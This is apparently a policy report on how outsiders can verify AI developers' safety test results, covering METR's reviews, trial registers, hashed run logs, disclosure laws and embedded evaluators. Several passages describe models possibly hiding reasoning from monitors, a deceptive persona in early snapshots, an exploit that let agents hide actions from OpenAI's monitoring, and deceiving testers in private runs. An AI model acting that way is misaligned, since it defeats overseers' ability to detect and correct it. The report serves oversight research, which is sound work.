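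These are all design claims. Brundage and colleagues explain what each level should be able to catch but give no measured detection rates. One way to get these rates would be to plant known errors and omissions in a practice record and count how many the auditors find. Without such results, a reviewer can use the level to find out what the auditors examined, but not to calculate the chance that they missed something. Several contributors also work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

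Audit conclusions can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the software around it. The paper therefore recommends that every conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they are no longer met. A reviewer can likewise remove the grade from any result whose model version or setup has changed since the check.

### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

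An early case shows how much an outsider can establish mainly by reading and asking questions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy, and published it alongside two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

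METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and followed up on some of the answers in writing and in calls with staff.

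METR's follow-up questions went beyond test scores. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, how much more computing power had gone into the new model, and whether training could have taught the model to disguise its written reasoning. It also asked about a deceptive persona in early snapshots and how Anthropic had dealt with it, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. A reader of the public report would have known too little to ask some of these questions.

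METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might act on bad intentions almost by instinct, without writing anything a monitor could find. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it led to a significant sabotage risk. It also thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks in a test setup that used much more computation, such as one that took the most common answer from 1,000 attempts. Anthropic had not reported results from such a setup.

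The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

METR also checked Anthropic's redactions by comparing the public report with the full internal one. It confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and judged that the redactions protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse. On METR's advice, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, though the estimate itself stayed secret. METR could therefore vouch for the public report's completeness relative to the internal one, but the comparison could not show whether the internal report covered everything Anthropic had found.

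The evidence in this case was verified to different degrees. METR had measured the models' time horizons with its own tasks, but it did so earlier and not for this review. The sample data from the alignment tests count as shared logs. The checklist answers are Anthropic's own statements, which METR had to trust. Because METR could not publish the answers, the public has to trust its reading of them.

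In later reviews, the developer's report also had more than one version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated February 11. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3, and METR reviewed that as well. When METR (2026) released both reviews on March 12, it expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the revised one in content, though not necessarily in wording. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's analysis of risks from automated research. Each pair of reviews came with an account of the differences, and METR promised another review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. A reviewer who relies on such an assessment should therefore record which version of the report the outside assessor read, as well as which version of the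 model the report describes.

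## How can tests that were never reported be brought to light?

To find tests that a developer withheld, a reviewer needs a list of tests from another source, preferably one made before anyone knew the results. Drug regulators have kept such lists of trials for decades, and researchers have used them to count the trials that were never published in medical journals.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

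For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues identified 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They then searched for the matching journal articles. The table compares the FDA's judgement of each trial's main outcome with what the journals printed.

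| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive, but the FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive.

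The missing results also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo. The average effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was 32% too high. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

Missing trials account for only part of the inflation. In the FDA's data, the average effect for the published trials alone was 0.37, so leaving out whole trials added about 0.06. The other 0.04 came from how the articles reported the trials they covered. Eleven articles presented a favourable result as if it had been the main one, and nine of these omitted the planned main result. An auditor who counted only missing trials would have overlooked about two-fifths of the inflation.

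The FDA could see the difference because companies had to register with it every trial they intended to use in support of an application. They had to specify in the trial protocol, in advance, how they would collect and analyse the data. They then had to report the results of those analyses and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analysed themselves. Nobody could have reconstructed this record from the journals. Turner and colleagues knew of no statistical test for selective reporting that could reliably detect it or rule it out. Even with the FDA's files, they could not tell how much of the bias came from companies not submitting articles and how much from journals rejecting them.

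### How well registration works

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring trials to be registered before the first patient enrols as a condition of publication. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also submit summary results, generally within a year of completion, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). Fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appear to fall under the law.

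Reporting improved over the same period. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA had not judged positive (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The new rules were probably a major reason, although lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants may also have made companies more careful.

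Selective reporting persisted in two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine, neither of which had shown a significant benefit on its own. The company published them only as a pooled analysis, which departed from the planned method of handling patients who had dropped out, and the combined result was positive. Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the planned method and found no significant effect.

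Many sponsors still do not comply with the reporting law. An internal FDA analysis announced in 2026 found that 29.6% of the studies that very probably had to report results, and had passed their deadline, had none on ClinicalTrials.gov. On March 30 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that the FDA's public list of violations shows no fines in the past five years.

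The law may increase reporting even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 46% of the trials in its sample had posted summary results, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under a legal or funder's mandate. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

Journals also unevenly enforce their rule that trials must be registered in advance. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials that had broken this rule and found that journals eventually published 155 of them. Researchers had registered 146 of the 176 late, with a median delay of 193 days. Of the 72 authors who answered a question about registration when they submitted a late-registered trial, 60 wrongly claimed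 to have registered in advance.

Some sponsors instead change a trial's start date in the register, which makes a late registration look like an early one. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, checked 11,908 trials from 2015 and found 235 (2.0%) with such a change. In 158 of these, the sponsor changed the date after the trial had ended. Some changes may be honest corrections, and Holst and Carlisle found no proof of intent. They could find the changes because the register's website keeps every earlier version of an entry.

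So even a badly enforced register lets people count missing results. The FDA can calculate its 29.6% figure only because the trials without results are listed in the register. AI developers' withheld tests usually have no public entry, so outsiders cannot calculate a similar figure.

### Where AI testing differs

A register of AI tests has to record the exact version tested, or reviewers will spend their time on failures that are no longer relevant. An unpublished drug trial is evidence about the product on sale because the compound hasn't changed since the trial. But an AI developer may save a new checkpoint every week, and a bad result for a version it abandoned in March may be weak evidence about the one it releases in June.

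AI tests are also far cheaper and more numerous than clinical trials. A typical trial in the 2008 comparison had about 150 patients, and the staff who treated them knew about it. A developer can run a 200-question test in minutes, repeat it overnight and delete the output, perhaps without anyone outside the team noticing. Researchers can reasonably fill in a form for each clinical trial, but developers could not do so for thousands of test runs a week.

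In other respects, AI is easier to monitor. Test software can record every prompt and answer, so it can also file register entries automatically. A reviewer who doubts a result can repeat the run for much less than a new clinical trial would cost, if the developer has kept the checkpoint.

### Filing the plan before the results

In a test plan, the developer commits to what it will test, how it will score the answers and what each result would mean. It deposits the plan with someone who records the date. The developer then runs the test and later releases the result together with the plan, so readers can see whether it departed from the plan.

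A plan has to be specific to be useful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, calls for a publicly verifiable plan dated before the evaluation is built. The plan should state the intended claims, the type of tasks, the testers' access to the model, and the criteria for including or excluding tasks. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, a developer must at least state which results would have changed its conclusions. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

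The plan should also include the scoring rule. In OpenAI's biological test of GPT-6 Astra, the score passed the threshold for concern only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If OpenAI had filed that rule beforehand, readers would not have to wonder whether it might have counted refusals differently after another result.

Developers whose model keeps changing can still plan tests in advance by registering a rule for choosing which version to test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* uses such a rule. On March 25, 2026, the researchers filed a complete protocol with 11 test configurations. It covered future mid-tier conversational models from four named companies, excluding small and special-purpose variants. They then tested the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, as the main check and five later ones as follow-ups. Since no one could have tested these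 models before the filing date, the researchers could not have fitted the plan to the results. A developer could similarly file its plan before training ends and name "the checkpoint we propose to release" as the model to be tested.

Test plans will still change after they are registered. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how test rules affect rankings, registered its rules before running anything and then logged 147 amendments. It reports keeping every negative result and halting four defective launches. A long list of amendments is not a sign of bad faith, but readers need to know when each one was made and when the results became known, because an amendment made after a poor result deserves much less trust.

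Registered Reports, a publishing model in which journals review a study's plan before its results exist, give some idea of how much this can matter. In *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, tairc cites a comparison in psychology in which 44% of Registered Reports supported their hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may use the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference.

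A developer could run a test in private before filing a dated plan for it, or file several plans and later draw attention to the one that worked. Detecting either practice requires a record of the runs themselves.

### An entry for every run

A run register records each test run when it starts. The test software sends the register the model version, test name, setup, planned number of questions and purpose, and receives a serial number. When the run ends, the software adds the result or the reason it stopped. An outsider keeps the register, so the developer cannot delete an entry.

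A register can reveal unreported runs if developers enter each run when it starts. In the earlier example, a developer made ten internal runs and gave a reviewer the best three. If it had registered runs only after they finished, it could have entered just those three. With entries made at the start, the reviewer would see ten serial numbers but only three results, and could ask for the other seven. The register would also show how many batches a developer needed before it got 300 trials without a failure.

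The reviewer can accept that some runs failed for reasons other than the model's performance. If the connection to the model broke after 20 questions, the developer can give that reason in the register entry and support it with the log. tairc distinguishes a negative result, which answers a sound question unfavourably, from an invalid one, which cannot support any conclusion because the method was faulty. The developer may exclude invalid runs from the average, but if they stay in the register, the reviewer can check whether the excluded runs were mostly the low-scoring ones.

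The register works only if the developer uses it. If a script loads the model without requesting a number, nothing in the register will show that it ran.

### Scores that stay and questions outsiders keep

Public leaderboards could apply a similar rule to scores. When a developer submits a model, the organiser would assign it a permanent entry and publish the score after a fixed period, whatever it is. The developer could still decide not to release the model, but could not withdraw the score. Such a rule would have exposed the private variants on Chatbot Arena and let readers see the winning score beside the others the company chose it from. tairc recommends a related practice for corrections, keeping an old negative result visible beside the update.

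A no-withdrawal rule covers only tests run on the leaderboard that adopts it. A developer could test several versions elsewhere and submit only the best one, or it could avoid the leaderboard for fear of a permanent bad score. A fixed delay before publication may make developers less likely to stay away by protecting their launch plans.

Outsiders, rather than developers, can also hold the test questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private while publishing its design, including what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They cite a finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised published answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested companies' face-recognition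 software on images that the companies never see, and it publishes detailed reports of the results.

The owner of a hidden test also knows how many attempts a developer has made, because the developer has to come to the owner for each one. The owner can publish that number with the score, limit it, or adjust the score for the luck in choosing the best attempt. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, gives competitors feedback on one set of questions during development and ranks them on another.

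However, the questions in a hidden test can leak, because the test's owner often has to send them to the developer's computers to get the model's answers, and the developer could log them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school examinations, where candidates remember only some of what they read. They also warn that a private company that owns a test and sells services to developers has a conflict of interest. The owner can count attempts accurately only if it can tell who is behind each account.

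### One log from run to check

A developer can keep a log private and later prove that the log is unaltered by using a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

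Take a run of the 200-question test.

1. At 9:00 on a Monday, the test software requests an entry. It sends a hash of the model file and a hash of the test plan, and the register returns the number 412.
2. The run ends at 11:30 with 140 correct answers. The software puts every prompt, answer and score into one log file and adds a long random string.
3. The software calculates the hash of this file and sends it to the register, which records the time. The log itself stays with the developer.
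4. Six months later, a reviewer asks for log 412 and receives the file, including the random string.
5. The reviewer calculates the hash and compares it with the one from that Monday.

The random string keeps the score secret in the meantime. If the file contained only the number of correct answers, anyone could hash all 201 possible scores and see which one matched.

If the hashes agree, the reviewer knows that the log existed in this form on that Monday. If the developer had since changed even one wrong answer to a right one, the hashes would differ. But a match does not prove that the log is accurate, because someone could have edited the log before depositing the hash or tested a different model from the one named in the entry.

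Checking that a log is unaltered does not reveal whether there were other runs. If the developer ran the test ten times and deposited only the log with the highest score, 150 correct answers, the reviewer's check would succeed even though the record was incomplete. If every run must have a numbered entry when it starts, the ten runs would have entries 412 to 421, and the reviewer could ask for the other nine logs.

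The register can protect its sequence of entries by including in each new entry the hash of the previous one. Anyone who removed entry 415 would then break the link to 416. To hide the gap, they would have to recalculate every later entry, and an outsider who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. However, a developer could still run a test without requesting an entry for it.

### Signed results from protected hardware

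Protected hardware could ensure that the log matches what happened in a run. Some processors have a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program it has loaded. The developer would load the model and the test software there. The hardware would measure both, run the test and sign the result with a secret key. A reviewer could then check the signature to confirm that the score came from that model and test software.

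Even if hardware signs each test result, a developer could discard the unfavourable ones. To expose missing results, the hardware would have to number them all, and the reviewer would have to see the whole sequence. The reviewer must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a signature does not make the result of a badly designed test meaningful.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of large AI vendors as of May 22, 2026. Three of them, AWS Bedrock, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI, offered customers tools for testing models and reporting the results. None of these tools signed the results cryptographically, so anyone who receives a report has to trust whoever produced it. OpenAI had also scheduled its tool to close on November 30, 2026. The survey covers products for customers and does not show how the companies protect their own internal logs.

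Anthropic and Google already sign passages of a model's reasoning so that their systems can recognise the passages when a customer sends them back. These signatures do not let an outsider verify where a whole answer came from, but they show that signing model output at commercial scale is practical.

Ansari rates protected hardware for running models as two to three years from use, because the technology exists but vendors have not built it into their products. Certificates for each answer would need perhaps five to ten years of research, as would zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a particular model gave an answer without revealing the model. These proofs currently take far too much computation to produce for a leading model. The estimates are rough. A second rater checked seven of Ansari's 20 ratings and agreed with five.

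### Looking for runs outside the register

Every test run uses computing power, whether or not it was registered. An auditor can therefore add up what the registered runs should have used and compare the total with the usage records. All four vendors in Ansari's survey count the tokens in each customer request for billing, and developers presumably keep similar records of their own use.

Suppose each run of the 200-question test uses 10,000 tokens per question, or two million in total. The register lists ten runs, which should use 20 million tokens, but the testing team's account shows 65 million. The extra 45 million would be enough for 22 more runs. There may be an innocent reason, such as longer answers or a different project, but the auditor can now ask the team what the extra tokens were used for.

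The method is much weaker when tests share an account with other work. If a research department uses ten billion tokens a month and the auditor can explain all but 1% of them, the remainder is 100 million tokens, enough to hide 50 runs. Compute records are therefore best at revealing tests that use a lot of compute, such as long agent tasks, or tests on a separate account. The developer must also keep the records long enough. By default, for example, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs of customer requests for 30 days, which would be too short for a review months after testing. Runs on rented computers elsewhere would appear only if the auditor also saw the bills for them.

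People may remember what the records omit. An auditor can choose staff at random, interview them separately, ask which tests they worked on, and compare their answers with the register. If five of 50 employees knew about an unreported test and the auditor interviewed ten of the 50, the chance of reaching at least one of the five would be

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.69

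Interviewing the right person may still fail to uncover a test if that person is afraid to answer or has forgotten it. A confidential channel to someone outside the company lets employees come forward without waiting for an interview, but they need to know that the company was supposed to register the test. As more testing runs automatically, fewer people can notice a missing result.

### Cost, secrecy and private rehearsals

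A register takes up people's time more than computing time. Calculating a hash takes seconds, as do the checks in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* on an ordinary processor. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), registering studies in advance can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers generally recommend it. AI research venues did not require it. Confusion about the rules adds to the burden, as it has for staff who register clinical trials.

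One way to save effort is to give every run a short automatic entry and require a full written account only for results that the developer cites or the reviewer selects. A developer might offer instead to register only the tests that it will use in the release decision, but that would defeat the purpose, because it could choose those tests after seeing the scores.

A register of test runs could also expose company secrets. If the developer adds a random string to a log before hashing it, the hash reveals nothing about the log's content, but a competitor might infer from the number and timing of runs that a launch is near. The developer could avoid this by leaving the register with an auditor who keeps it confidential until some time after the release.

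The antidepressant trials show the harm in keeping such a register confidential for too long. The FDA could base its approvals on the full record, but doctors relied on the journals and saw an inflated effect, in some cases for years. For the older drugs, Turner et al. had to use paper copies of reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. A confidential register can improve the decisions of the people who see it, but buyers and the public will need at least the number of test runs and a summary of their results.

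Tests of dangerous knowledge need more protection because a transcript may contain instructions for a weapon. An auditor can confirm such a log without publishing it, and can check part of it without receiving the rest. The software hashes each of the 200 transcripts, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is the only one it deposits. The developer can later prove that a transcript belongs to the set by showing the auditor that transcript and at most eight hashes. The auditor chooses which transcripts to check, so the developer cannot select harmless ones. If a result would expose a weakness that attackers could exploit, tairc recommends a delay with a documented timetable, followed by a public account where possible.

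The most difficult objection is that developers will do trial runs outside the register and enter only the run they expect to go well. They need some trial runs to find faults in the test, and counting each one as an official result would discourage careful preparation. The register can let developers label a run as a "trial", provided they have to do so before it starts, so that they can't reclassify a disappointing run afterwards.

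Using new questions in the official run reduces the benefit of private test runs. After the developer asks to enter the official run, an outsider can draw 200 questions at random from a large hidden pool, so that any luck in the private runs does not carry over to the official score. Similarly, in tests for rare failures, running more private batches does not improve a faulty system's chance of getting through a new batch without a failure.

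Fresh questions protect the accuracy of the official score, but they will not reveal that a model deceived its testers once in a private run if it behaves well in the official one. A reviewer would have to learn of the earlier incident from discrepancies in usage records or from someone who saw it happen.

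## What must developers disclose, and how independent are the checkers?

None of the American or European rules for leading AI models requires a developer to disclose its whole test history. Most require a written safety policy and a summary of the developer's risk assessments. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028, and the European Union's code of practice already calls for independent tests. The outside checkers still depend on developers for access, and some also depend on them for money or permission to publish.

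### What the rules require

The state laws call the policy document a framework. In it, the developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people.

| Rule | What the developer must produce | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A public framework, a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state about models used internally | None required, but the report must describe any part that outsiders played |
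| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety protocols and reports of serious incidents | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A public framework that covers the use of outside assessors | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
| California SB 813 (passed September 2026) | Nothing | The state approves verifiers, which developers may hire if they wish |
| California AB 1405 (registration by 2029) | Nothing | AI auditors must register with the state |
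| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A report on each model for the EU's AI Office | Tests by independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary pledges to monitor models' abilities and behaviour | An outside auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |

SB 53 requires developers to report which risks they assessed and what they concluded, but not how many runs they made, which checkpoints they tested or what they left out. A developer that reported only the best of ten runs could therefore meet the reporting duty, although it might break the law's separate ban on misleading statements.

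The Illinois law goes further by requiring a large developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An audit of compliance is narrower than a check that the company reported all its results. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before release. An auditor can confirm that it did so without learning that it ran the test ten times and cited one result. The auditor would find the other nine runs only by asking for them, and only if the company had kept a record such as the run register described earlier.

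SB 813 lets organisations earn the state's approval as verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require developers to hire them, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five verifiers. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce.

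The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. It gives a regulator more information than the American laws do. The developer's report to the AI Office must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from evaluations, so officials can see what the scores are based on. But the samples come only from evaluations that the developer has reported. The code also waives the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

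Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. According to NPR, it was a sign that the government would not regulate for now. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) claims that the administration uses an unpublished framework to decide which leading models companies can release. If so, outsiders cannot compare its rules with the others. A freedom-of-information request produced 132 pages, which he says revealed very little.

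### What follows a false statement

California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

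The EU rule also covers omissions more clearly. A developer can be fined for giving the European Commission incorrect, misleading or incomplete information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission formally requests every run of a given test, the developer can therefore be fined for leaving any out, but the Commission has to know which test to ask about.

In California, a prosecutor could argue that reporting one good run and withholding nine bad ones is misleading, even if the reported score is accurate. But the prosecutor would first have to find out about the bad runs. The most likely source is probably an employee who saw the withheld results, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The accord carries no legal penalties.

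### Models that outsiders never get to use

The most successful outside check so far has been to rerun a test on the released model, as Epoch did with GPQA Diamond. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally, which may be its strongest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable of them estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The estimate comes from interviews and informal polls, so it is weak evidence of the true effect, but customers could not test the model themselves.

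SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. The EU code requires a description of how the model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither rule specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. A developer could therefore send the state a summary that contains only general reassurances.

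They propose a list of questions that would be harder to answer vaguely. One is how long the models work without human direction, in seconds, minutes, hours or days. Others are what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, what share of the company's computing work goes to internal models, and whether testers have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Developers would report benchmark scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. To protect trade secrets, they would give the public a general summary and give the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

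Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what a general summary can leave out. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

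The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which mattered more to a reviewer than which side it fell on. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

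METR's own November estimate of about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) was close to the same threshold. It compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores with the rate before October 2025. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot follow most of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and tell readers which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

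Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up, increasing the risk that worried METR. This is a serious reason to withhold details about what makes AI research faster, but not to withhold how far an estimate is from a threshold, because that reveals no method.

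### Who pays the evaluators

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes independent evaluators from those a developer hires under contract, which it calls second parties. By that definition, much of what companies describe as third-party testing is second-party testing.

Even with the broader definition, there is little external evaluation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same few evaluators worked for several developers, and the developers had partly funded some of these evaluators. The count relies on what companies and funders disclose, so it could miss evaluations and payments.

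Money is only one way a developer can influence the result. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators for their time, and that its own experts then received the raw data, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The evaluators may have tested freely, but the company interpreted their findings. xAI reported commissioning outside tests but did not name the testers, so nobody could ask them about the tests.

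METR takes no payment for evaluations and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It accepts free access and tokens from AI companies, which it uses for both its research and its evaluations. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator could still lose most of its access if it antagonized every developer. Kalkar and colleagues describe the general problem that developers decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public may read.

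Evaluators may also benefit from alarming results. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that journalists, founders and social media reward findings about frightening new abilities, which pressures evaluators to look for them. He suggests separating the technical work of testing from advocacy for more testing. Bodies with no stake in the industry, such as government institutes, would hire commercial firms to run the tests. A reviewer should therefore ask which errors would have helped the evaluator, as well as which would have helped the developer.

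### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works with access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long posted inspectors on site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to offer embedded evaluation, but the argument does not depend on that interest. An outsider who receives a finished model a few days before launch cannot examine what earlier versions did inside the company.

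The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

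METR and Redwood each also sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the patches.

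On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

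Publication terms differ more between these arrangements than access does.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio and others on Anthropic's lowest tier | Enough for a narrow review | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions |
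| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Private reports, internal data and interviews | Its conclusions, after Anthropic has redacted any non-public information it chooses |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Its assessments without approval, after redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's tiers for evaluators. A middle tier gives evaluators more information than the lowest and lets them publish without permission. METR is so far the only organisation on the top tier, where it may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

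The arrangement in the last row of the table is clearly better than the others because Anthropic can no longer suppress a conclusion. It can still withhold information, and how much depends on how it applies the redaction categories. METR has not yet published a report under these terms. McCandlish stressed that the heavily redacted November study was separate, but it would be a poor sign if a similar share of the evidence were redacted from the first embedded report.

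OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He acknowledged that the first phase might lead to fuller access.

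Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments recommends terms that neither company has fully matched in public. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give its reason. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board, and the most serious ones eventually to a government body. Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, so the paper suggests vetting staff, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

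### Time to fix a problem before publication

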